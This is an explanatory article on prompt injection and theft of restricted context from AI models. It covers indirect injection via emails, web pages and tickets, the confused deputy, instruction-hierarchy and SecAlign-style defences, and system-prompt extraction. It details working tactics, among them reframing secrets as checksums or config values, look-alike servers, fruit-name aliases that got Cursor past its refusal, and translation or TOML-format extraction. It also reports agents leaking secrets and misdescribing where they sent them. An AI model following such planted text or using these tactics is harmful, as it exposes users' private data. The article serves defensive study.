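# Prompt injection and the theft of restricted context from AI models

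## What does a language model hold in its context, and who may see it?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its predictions depend on its context, which is all the text it processes when producing its next output: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of any searches or other actions. Companies have built such models into email programs, search engines, office software and coding tools, where the context often includes both text that only some people may read and text from strangers.

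Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the writer's instructions against the wishes of the developer or the user. An attacker who plants such text in an email or on a web page can lead the model to repeat, summarise or send out material that the attacker could not open directly. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the transfer of restricted data to someone not entitled to it. The attacker does not have to steal a password or exploit a fault in the mail server, because the model already has permission to read the private material. The risk therefore depends largely on which texts are in the context together and who is entitled to see each of them.

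### One request to an email assistant

Suppose Dana, who does the purchasing for a small firm, asks the assistant in her email program which suppliers are still waiting for a reply. The program adds other text before her question and sends it all to the model. The system prompt comes first. It contains the developer's instructions, which the user usually does not see. These might set the assistant's tone or include internal rules that the developer would rather keep private. Descriptions of the available tools follow. A tool is software that the model can use by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, which the program then carries out. Dana's assistant has tools for searching the mailbox, opening a web page and sending a message.

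The program may also add stored memory, meaning notes from earlier conversations. For instance, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that if one setting is on, the product may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. Dana's question comes next.

The model first outputs a tool call to search the mailbox. The program runs the search and places the matching emails in the context, a step that engineers call retrieval. The emails include a query from a regular supplier, a forwarded contract, and a message from an address Dana has never seen, since anybody who knows Dana's address can write to her. The model may then open an attachment or look up a contact, and the program adds each result to the context before the model writes its answer.

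Most of this stays in the context after the model answers. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, says that each response becomes part of the input for the next turn. The system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents and tool definitions all count towards the limit on what the model can read at once. On many of Anthropic's models that limit is a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), enough for thousands of ordinary emails. Office assistants draw on a similar mixture. Microsoft says its Copilot uses emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and whatever the user attaches.

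Dana's email program stores these items separately and labels each with its origin, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains in its *Chat templates* documentation that software joins the labelled messages into a single run of tokens, usually with special marker tokens to show where each speaker begins. In OpenAI's worked example for its gpt-oss models, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. A single string contains the general settings, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the question, the model's own reasoning, its tool call and the returned temperature, and ends with a marker that opens the model's next turn.

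The gpt-oss models use the labels to rank conflicting instructions. System and developer messages come first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool results last, so an email fetched by a tool ranks at the bottom. But the model applies this ranking itself as it predicts text, and no separate program keeps the email apart from the instructions. This is why a sentence in an email can affect the model as an instruction.

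### Restricted from whom?

Restricted context is text that the model can read but that a particular person, such as the user or an outsider, is not entitled to see. The same text can be restricted for one person and not for another. Dana, the user, may read her own mailbox, but almost no one else may. The developer may want to hide the system prompt from her. If the assistant's provider stores many customers' records together and a search returns another customer's record, neither Dana nor a stranger who writes to her is entitled to see it.

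| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Who is entitled to see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | The developer, and usually not Dana |
| Dana's question | Dana | Dana |
| Stored memory | The assistant, from Dana's earlier conversations | Dana |
| Email from a regular supplier | The supplier | Dana and the supplier |
| Email from an unknown address | A stranger | Dana and the stranger |
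| Another customer's record, retrieved by mistake | The provider | That customer and the provider's authorised staff |

Who wrote a text is independent of who may see it. The author affects whether the model should act on instructions in the text, and the permitted readers affect where the model may send it. The stranger's email is the least trustworthy item in the table, yet nobody needs to keep it secret from the stranger. The supplier's email deserves more trust and more protection.

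Ordinary access control solves only part of this problem. Microsoft states that Copilot reaches only data that the user can already access under existing permissions. This check stops Dana from using the assistant to read a colleague's files. It does not protect her own mail from a stranger, because the assistant works on her behalf and she is allowed to read every message in her mailbox.

Most of what Dana could lose lies outside the context at any moment. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* contrasts loading data up front with fetching it "just in time", where the model holds only file paths, stored queries or web links and uses tools to load the contents when it needs them. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, does both, placing certain project notes in the context at the start and finding other files by searching. Dana's context might likewise hold six emails, while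 the model could retrieve ten years of correspondence with a tool call.

If the text is already in the context, an attacker's planted instruction only has to make the model reproduce it, but if the text is still in the mailbox, the instruction must first make the model fetch it. An assistant with broad search tools can therefore expose far more than the current conversation contains, while one with no tools can expose only what is already in its context.

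### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the user is the attacker. If Dana types a message designed to make the assistant reveal its system prompt, the victim is the developer, and if she tries to get another customer's record, the victim is that customer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the injection in content that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The user is then normally the victim and may never see the injected text.

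Direct prompt injection came to public attention first. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, abandoned a translation task because the passage to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May, the month Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection".

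Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, so the database may run a fragment of a command that a visitor types. GPT-3 applications similarly joined the developer's instructions to the user's text. Willison also showed that the technique could expose the developer's instructions, by getting a translation prompt to appear in the output. Within days, Twitter users were doing the same to a recruitment company's automated account.

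In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro gave the name "prompt leaking" to attacks that make a model reveal its instructions. They compared it with "goal hijacking", in which the attacker makes the model print some chosen text, by trying simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 58.6% for goal hijacking. For prompt leaking it was 23.6% with the best wording and 2.9% with the worst, an early sign that testing a single attack phrase reveals little about how well a model protects its instructions. OpenAI has long since replaced the model they tested.

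In both of those studies the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on a model that someone else is using. They built a test assistant on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and gave it tools much like those of Dana's assistant, including web search, a page viewer, a URL fetcher, email, an address book and a small memory. The tools returned prepared material and touched no real accounts. The group also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's live search assistant, by putting instructions in parts of a web page's code that a browser does not display.

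Three demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues are relevant to restricted context. In one, an incoming email caused the test assistant to read the user's address book and forward the planted text to the contacts in it, so that it could affect their assistants too. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, and the text took effect again. In the third, the context contained no secret at the start. The injected instructions told the model to find out the user's real name. In a test conversation, it chatted with a supposed journalist until he gave his name, then offered him a link containing it. Greshake and colleagues tried this third attack on both their own assistant and Bing Chat.

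The group demonstrated what could happen but did not measure how often it would. Some attacks were fragile. For example, instructions planted in code comments to mislead a programming assistant were much less effective in larger programs. The paper found that effective defences were lacking at the time.

An injection is indirect if someone other than the user wrote it, however it enters the context. Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker's website that slips instructions into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into a chatbot. The user is still the victim, even though the instructions arrive in their own message.

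Jailbreaking, which people often confuse with prompt injection, means getting a model to break its maker's rules about content, for example by giving dangerous advice. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two think prompt injection can only embarrass the model's maker, and so ignore a threat to their own users' data.

### Three conditions for theft by an outsider

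In the same post, dated 16 June 2025, Willison wrote that an outsider can steal data through an AI system that uses tools when the system has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and can communicate with the outside world in a way that could send the data out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". The third condition requires an outbound channel, which is any way for model output to reach an outsider, such as a link, an image request, a message or a shared file.

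Dana's assistant meets all three conditions through email alone: her mailbox is private, anyone can put text into it by writing to her, and the assistant can send messages. A stranger's email could contain instructions to search for bank details and send them to an outside address, and that text would enter the context when Dana makes an innocent request about suppliers. Even without the sending tool, data may still leak through the web address of a link that Dana clicks or an image that her program loads.

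One tool can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is a connector that gave AI systems access to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone may file, read private code, and propose changes in a form that exposed that code. Researchers had found such leaks in many products since 2023, and Willison wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. No vendor could do that for users who combined tools from different sources themselves.

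The three conditions also need not occur in the same conversation. An assistant may save a stranger's instruction to its memory in one conversation, as the test assistant of Greshake and colleagues did, and receive the private data in a later one. Removing any one condition blocks the theft. Even when all three are present, the theft succeeds only if the model follows the planted instruction, and models differ widely in how often they do.

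The conditions apply to outsiders. A user who wants the system prompt needs much less, because the user already writes part of the context and reads the reply. The reply serves as the outbound channel.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because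 the compiler had permission to write there.

The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy traces the fault to a program that "serves two masters", holds some authority from each, and has no way to keep the two authorities apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Dana's assistant is in the same position when a stranger writes to her. The stranger supplies the instruction, but the assistant holds Dana's authority over the mailbox, so a permission check passes because Dana may read her own mail.

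Tymshare's engineers first let the compiler declare which authority it was using for each action, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules kept growing. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The trick would fail because the customer had no capability for the billing file.

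This remedy does not carry over to language models. Hardy's compiler did what its code prescribed, and the engineers could repair it by changing how it received permission. A model under injection carries out an attacker's task as if it were the user's, because nothing in a sequence of tokens reliably marks one sentence as Dana's wish and the next as content. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He advises designers to judge the possible damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

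## Why does a model follow instructions it finds in a document?

A language model's calculation has no step that separates commands from material to read. With a database, by contrast, a careful programmer can send the command and a visitor's text separately, and the database will never run the text as a command. In Dana's assistant, the markers showing where an email begins affect the output only as much as the model has learned in training to give them weight.

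Software can at least stop a stranger from forging a marker. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a well-written library keeps the text of a message from breaking out of its assigned role, although an attacker can still type an imitation of a marker. Correct labels also matter because providers train models to give more influence to text in privileged roles (*When Context Gets Root*, 2026). If a program files a stranger's text under the user's label, the text gets the user's influence. But a correct label does not guarantee that the model will treat the text accordingly.

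*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how much role labels affect what happens inside a model. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The researchers trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in the markers for five roles, including user, tool result and the model's own reasoning. Because the words were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the differences the markers caused.

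They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. In that last case, the probe gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text. The style of the text produced the same internal signal as the markers, and the signal matched the style when the two conflicted.

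The same thing happened when a sentence that sounds like a user's request arrived in a tool result, which is the situation that matters for Dana. Across four models, text in a user's style still had a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, even inside tool markers. Ye and colleagues also tried 1,000 times to make an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) upload a secret file, varying only the framing around a fixed planted command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. The probed models were of moderate size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

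Ye and colleagues infer from this that models which resist familiar attacks mostly recognise the attacks' patterns and do not track where text came from. Such a model would fail when an attacker finds a new phrasing.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers try to make models respect the labels by training them on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking like the one the gpt-oss models use to settle conflicts between instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the hierarchy exactly. The definition starts with every possible response and goes down the ranking, keeping only the responses that satisfy each level's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores the conflicting instructions at that level. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's request is ignored.

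The rule only settles conflicts between instructions, and a planted instruction may not conflict with any other. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of an email, and the email states that a proper summary includes a detail from elsewhere in her mailbox. If neither Dana nor the developer has ruled that out, the rule, read literally, allows the request. Blocking it requires a stricter principle that text in a tool result has no authority to request anything.

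Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on exercises that each contain a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed the instruction. A second model without safety guardrails fills the slot with an attack, tries it on GPT-5-Mini and revises it. GPT-5-Mini earns a reward when its response passes the check. It could pass many checks by refusing whenever a password comes up, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. When they left these requests out, the average score on tests of whether the model avoids needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

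Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, paying 127 people to attack the models and refine their messages as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% after the training, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 versus 33). Finally, the researchers held the trained model fixed and trained another model to attack it, and the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily.

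The training makes a model more likely to obey the hierarchy but doesn't guarantee it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which companies' proprietary models followed a lower-ranked request over a higher-ranked one. OpenAI describes the hierarchy as research towards models that can tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and calls robustness to such attacks "a hard, open problem".

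### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

SecAlign, a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, teaches the stricter principle. Its training examples pair an instruction with data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction into the data and prepare two responses. The good response answers the original request as if the insertion weren't there, and the bad one follows the inserted instruction.

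Training then minimises −log σ(β(a − b)) for each example. Here *a* is the logarithm of the ratio of the good response's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. The value *b* is the same for the bad response, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one, and the comparison with the original model limits how far the model drifts. The procedure adjusts the model's existing parameters and adds no barrier between instructions and data.

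Chen and colleagues found that the original SecAlign recipe made a model much worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call tools, Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of ordinary tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% after it. SecAlign had placed every simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request. The revised recipe, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half the injections at the beginning and uses the model's own answers as training examples. With this recipe, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than before any training, apparently because it also stopped failing to call tools. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

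Those attacks used fixed wording. In a separate test, the researchers used the model's own parameters to search for effective wording, and 47.1% of attacks succeeded against the defended model, compared with 98.1% against the undefended one. They write that prompt injection "is not solved".

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised recipe more severely on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in April 2026. The researchers trained an attacking model to beat each defended version and allowed it ten attempts on each of 1,024 examples. Meta-SecAlign barely helped, reducing the attacker's success rate from 97.9% of examples with no defence to 94.0%.

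Peng and colleagues blame the fact that such training gives a whole response a single verdict. A response can answer the user's question and also carry out the planted instruction, and a single verdict doesn't identify which words were bad. Their method, SecOPD, grades each token instead. The model responds to an input containing an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model, given the same task without the injection, calculates how probable each token of that response would have been. Training discourages tokens that are much less probable without the injection. After this training, the attacker succeeded on 9.0% of examples. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which test tool use that neither method saw in training, attack success rates were close, at 4.7% for SecOPD and 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign.

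Other recent work changes the attacks that the model trains on. In *SecPO* (2026), an attacking model keeps proposing new injections during training, and a judge model selects the ones that work best. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale. They trained an attacking model against a group of defending models that improved alongside it, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. On kinds of attack and scenario kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attempts, and 89% in the best result. In scenarios from a 2025 public contest, the attacking model succeeded less than 4% of the time. Even so, the researchers write that robustness "remains far from solved".

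Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning exploit the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), such attacks succeeded at rates reaching 95% or more on GPT-5.1 and below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can therefore make these attacks succeed less often, but it remains unclear whether GPT-5.6 has learned to track the source of text or to recognise many more attacks. Only the former would protect it against phrasings that nobody has thought of yet.

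### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much the wording of a planted instruction matters when its effect stays the same. They gave a model a policy, a secret, a request to summarise a web page, and the page itself. The secret was an invented string that unlocked nothing. The policy let the model send the secret only to one trusted server and forbade showing it to the user. The model could finish the task or call a tool for sending data, which only recorded what the model tried to send. Each trial compared a clean page with a poisoned one. An attack counted as successful only if the model kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after the poisoned one.

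Rahman and Kim first tested ten classes of plainly worded attack, including direct commands, text hidden in the page's code, false policy notices and encoded instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, leaked in 19.5% of trials and GPT-4o mini in 10.0%. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, did not leak in any of its 200 trials.

The researchers then tried eight variants of one attack class, including a plain version for comparison. The other seven either presented the secret as something a routine step required, such as a checksum or a configuration value, or gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of these trials. It leaked every time the page presented the secret as an integrity signature (a code for checking that data has not changed) or as a configuration value. With one look-alike server, GPT-4o reported that it was posting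 the content to "the trusted collector".

GPT-4o mini leaked in 62.5% of trials, but never with the configuration wording that always worked on GPT-4o. A page that defeats one model may therefore fail on another. Rahman and Kim also tested four small open models. On three of them, the reframed attacks succeeded far more often than the plain ones. The fourth, Mistral 7B, leaked at about the same rate under both.

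GPT-4o followed reframed attacks because they looked like part of its task, and ignored plain ones because they looked out of place. Rahman and Kim call this instruction/data confusion. The confidentiality policy had almost no effect, so the reframing wasn't working by overriding it. When Rahman and Kim deleted the policy, plain attacks still failed every time. Reframed attacks succeeded in 38.1% of trials without the policy and 31.9% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

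Words on the attacker's page triggered GPT-4o's caution. The researchers started with a page that had succeeded in all ten trials and changed only the name of the field meant to hold the secret and the clause explaining it. The secret and its destination stayed the same. GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 20 trials when the new name described a credential, such as a key, and in 10 of 40 when it described an arbitrary identifier.

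Bland wording does not always work. The researchers wrote thirteen new pages from scratch, and all of them failed over 130 trials. Rewording a page that already worked was far easier. Five paraphrases of the signature attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%, and Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tries three of them has about a 96% chance of finding one that succeeds. The average success rate over a fixed list of wordings therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can retry.

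### Which defences closed the gap

Rahman and Kim used an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B for their main comparison of defences. Besides the reframed attacks, they tested attacks that used text on the page to request the secret in an encoded form that a filter's designers might not anticipate.

| Defence | Leaks under reframed attacks | Leaks under encoded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
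| Separate channel for untrusted text | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Allow-list of destinations | 0% | 0% |
| Planner that never sees the page, reader that never holds the secret | 0% | 0% |

The order of the first three rows means little, because each figure comes from one run, and two identical runs on GPT-4o gave 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials. But none of the three figures was near zero. SecAlign was working as designed, since it blocked a standard injection in all 20 control trials while the undefended model obeyed every one. Its failure on the reframed attacks shows that protection learned on text tasks did not extend to an agent guarding a secret.

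The zeros in the last two rows follow from the design. An allow-list blocks every destination not on it, including legitimate ones, regardless of the message's contents. In the split agent, the planner chooses the tool call without reading the attacker's text, and the reader has no access to the secret. The split agent produced a usable summary in nine of ten clean trials, but it would have more trouble with tasks where the next action depends on a page's contents.

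Rahman and Kim also tried simpler defences on GPT-4o. Forbidding the model to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the secret "in any form" cut reframed leaks to zero in 120 trials. When the instruction named the specific behaviours but left out "in any form", the leak rate rose to 48.8%. A separate GPT-4o mini model, asked only to judge whether a page requested a secret, flagged all 80 reframed pages and no clean ones. Its instructions described the behaviours under test, so the researchers treat that result as an upper bound. A filter that searched outgoing data for the secret failed when the page asked for an encoded copy. A filter that also decoded the expected formats still missed a simple letter-substitution cipher every time.

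The study tested only models that were old or small when the paper appeared. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and the other four have between seven and nine billion parameters. The agent took a single action, whereas a real one could try again after a block or spread a secret over several messages. Rahman and Kim also tried four kinds of page, three of them from the reframed set, on the ChatGPT product in their own account, and it leaked in none of 48 valid trials. They could not tell whether a different model, a filter or the product's own instructions stopped the attack.

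### Two attacks on real products

The laboratory pattern also appears in products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary action items, the sender asks the reader to extract an employee's name and address, then claims the assistant has full authorisation to submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process.

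The case appears to be ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, although OpenAI does not use that name. According to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025 and patched the flaw in early August. OpenAI says most such attempts on ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse.

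Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that more closely matches the finding about credentials. It targeted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, connected to the ticket-tracking service Jira. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so a stranger can write text that the agent will read. The researcher planted a ticket asking for API keys, the passwords that programs use, and Cursor refused on security grounds. A second ticket referred to the secret by the name of a fruit and described what the string looked like. When a developer asked Cursor to deal with that ticket, the agent found an access token in the project's files and sent it out.

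Cursor was running in a mode that lets it act without asking for approval. Willison writes that, in the attack on the access token, Cursor will act on the planted instructions "at least some of the time". In a second test, the researcher placed dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer. Cursor refused several requests for them, then found them when a ticket used another invented name. The researcher had switched off automatic approval for this test as a precaution, so the agent stopped before sending anything.

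Zenity Labs reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Cursor's team replied three days later that this was "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to sources of trusted content. Zenity Labs reports no fix.

### Are more capable models safer?

There is some evidence that smarter models are less vulnerable to plain injected commands. OpenAI writes that this has been the trend, and Rahman and Kim's plainly worded tests fit that view, with leaks falling from 19.5% on the smallest of three models to none on GPT-4o. Their reframed tests show that this protection was narrow. Across six models, resistance to plain attacks did not predict how much reframing would help an attacker.

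Greater capability can increase the risk, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. Chen and colleagues compared three Llama models without defensive training, and the most capable had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark they report. The comparison was small and limited to one family, and the models may differ in ways other than capability.

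Results on newer commercial models depend on the kind of attack. Chen and colleagues found that planted instructions to misuse a tool succeeded 20.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 0.2% on GPT-5. On a test that hides a harmless question in a text, GPT-5 did worse, answering the hidden question in 52.6% of cases, compared with 37.4% for GPT-4o. Developers have strong reasons to train against tool attacks, and that training may not have extended to harmless ones. Commercial services may also include hidden safeguards, so these figures describe whole systems, not just the models.

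The clearest evidence that resistance is a separate skill from general ability comes from GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that training it against an attacking model made it much better at resisting malicious instructions and left its ordinary abilities unchanged. This suggests that a capable model is safer mainly against the kinds of attack its developer has trained it to resist.

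## How do models come to repeat their hidden instructions and stored text?

A model leaks text by reproducing it, and language models copy easily from their context. To produce each token, a model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight and draws most on the tokens with the highest weights. Attention lets the model find a passage and continue it word by word, which is usually what people want. When Dana asks for a supplier's email in French, or as a table, the assistant has to rewrite it in another form. The system prompt is in the same context, and nothing in the calculation makes it harder to copy than the email.

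The main protection for a system prompt is the model's trained habit of refusing to reveal it. According to *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), extraction works mainly because this habit competes with the habit of doing what the user asks.

In most extraction experiments, the attacker is the user, who reads every reply and can try again after a refusal. An attacker who puts the same request in a document needs an outbound channel to receive the text and usually cannot respond to a refusal, and the request arrives in a low-ranked tool result. But more is at stake, because a stranger has a reason to steal Dana's mail, while Dana herself does not. The experiments below show how readily a model reveals text once it accepts a request, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would accept one from a document.

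### Refusals that cover only the plain question

A model may refuse to state its instructions and still translate, reformat or continue them, because each of those looks like a routine task on text it already has. Innocent questions can also expose the instructions. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that asking an assistant how it can help invites an answer drawn from its system prompt, where the developer described its role. An attacker can also spread the request over several messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about an assistant's guidelines and later asks for the precise wording, though an honest user could send either message.

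Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested whether models that protect secrets under direct questioning still do so when asked for their system prompt in a different format. They wrote 80 system prompts for assistants in fields such as finance and healthcare, each containing confidential information such as a key. They kept the 46 whose secrets all seven of their models protected under direct questioning. They then asked for the system prompt using the same request each time, changing only the output format. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each reply revealed anything confidential, including fragments and paraphrases.

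Configuration file formats worked best. With one of them, TOML, GPT-4.1-mini leaked in 91% of cases, GPT-3.5-turbo in 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 63%. Encodings that make text unreadable did far worse. With Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, the same models leaked in 9%, 4% and 4% of cases, even though the researchers had first checked that each model could produce the formats they tested it on. If the attacks worked by disguising the secret, the encodings should have done better than the configuration formats, which anyone can read. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the models treated the request as an ordinary formatting task.

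Part of the gap may have a cause other than format, because the researchers describe the direct questions as asking for the protected details and the later requests as asking for the whole system prompt. The rates for three of the models also fit 29, 30 and 34 prompts better than 46. Most of the seven models were small or old when the study appeared, including GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, and Llama 3 8B, from 2024.

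Careful wording of the system prompt reduced leakage much more on some models than on others. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite each prompt as explicit rules that forbade partial or reconstructable disclosure and took priority over any user request. Leakage with TOML then fell from 63% to 7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 91% to 41% on GPT-4.1-mini, and from 87% to 61% on Llama 3 8B.

### Do newer models hold out?

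Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran a broader and more recent test in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They took all 363 models that accept and produce text listed on 6 October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Each model received a random 16-character code in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get each model to print the code. The agent got the code from 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not take part, for example because they handled only audio.

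The agent began by asking each model to translate its instructions into French. This request alone got the code from 116 models, even though their system prompt listed translation among the forbidden ways to reveal it. Models can therefore leak hidden text even when developers have forbidden the specific method. French accounts for many more captures than any other language in the study, but this doesn't show that French works better, because the agent tried it first and stopped testing each model once it had the code.

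The 50 models that did not reveal the code include most of the newest ones from leading American companies on the list, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 revealed it, as did recent Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Later in the campaign, the agent held about 2,700 more conversations, using tactics that ranged from invented languages to forged tool results, and made only one capture.

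That is progress, but it has not been steady, since GPT-5 resisted the attacks and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. Resistance also shows only that these attempts failed. Serpa and colleagues counted a capture only when the exact code appeared in the reply, so a model that revealed the code in altered form would still count among the 50. The code was also meaningless, and a model might protect a bank password more or less closely than a random string.

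### Twelve hundred live applications

In both of those studies the researchers wrote the prompts, but Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, attacked applications that other people had built and published. They picked 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and services from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application extraction queries from public security communities, ten times each.

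The researchers found that 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their system prompts. The rate ranged from 81% on the most resistant platform to 93.5% on the least resistant, but the researchers did not say which platform had which rate. About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure, so such an instruction often fails. Measuring how much it helps would also require the same percentage for the 136 applications that did not leak.

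Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, in enough detail to rebuild it, according to the researchers. More damaging leaks were rarer, with 5.1% exposing workflow details such as tool names and parameters, and 4.7% exposing material from the application's private documents. Developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses, appeared in 2.9%, and credentials or similar access secrets appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One popular travel planner had the key to a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account. A further 0.8%, mostly on one platform, contained the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, which would help an attacker plan around them.

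All six companies acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues say the problem is unresolved and no vendor has a standard fix.

### How researchers tell a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions can make some up. Serpa and colleagues avoided this problem with their random code, which no model could guess, but that only works when the researcher writes the system prompt. For live applications, Yang and colleagues asked the developer to confirm the leak if they could find contact details. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten repetitions gave consistent content and two researchers independently judged it genuine from the logs.

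Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, also rely on consistency, and they tested how far it can be trusted. Their agent, JustAsk, has 28 conversational strategies, from plain requests to long sequences that build up small agreements. For each target it chooses the strategy *s* with the highest value of r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ), where r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate so far, N is the total number of attempts, nₛ is the number made with that strategy, and c is a constant. The second term is large for strategies the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on an early success.

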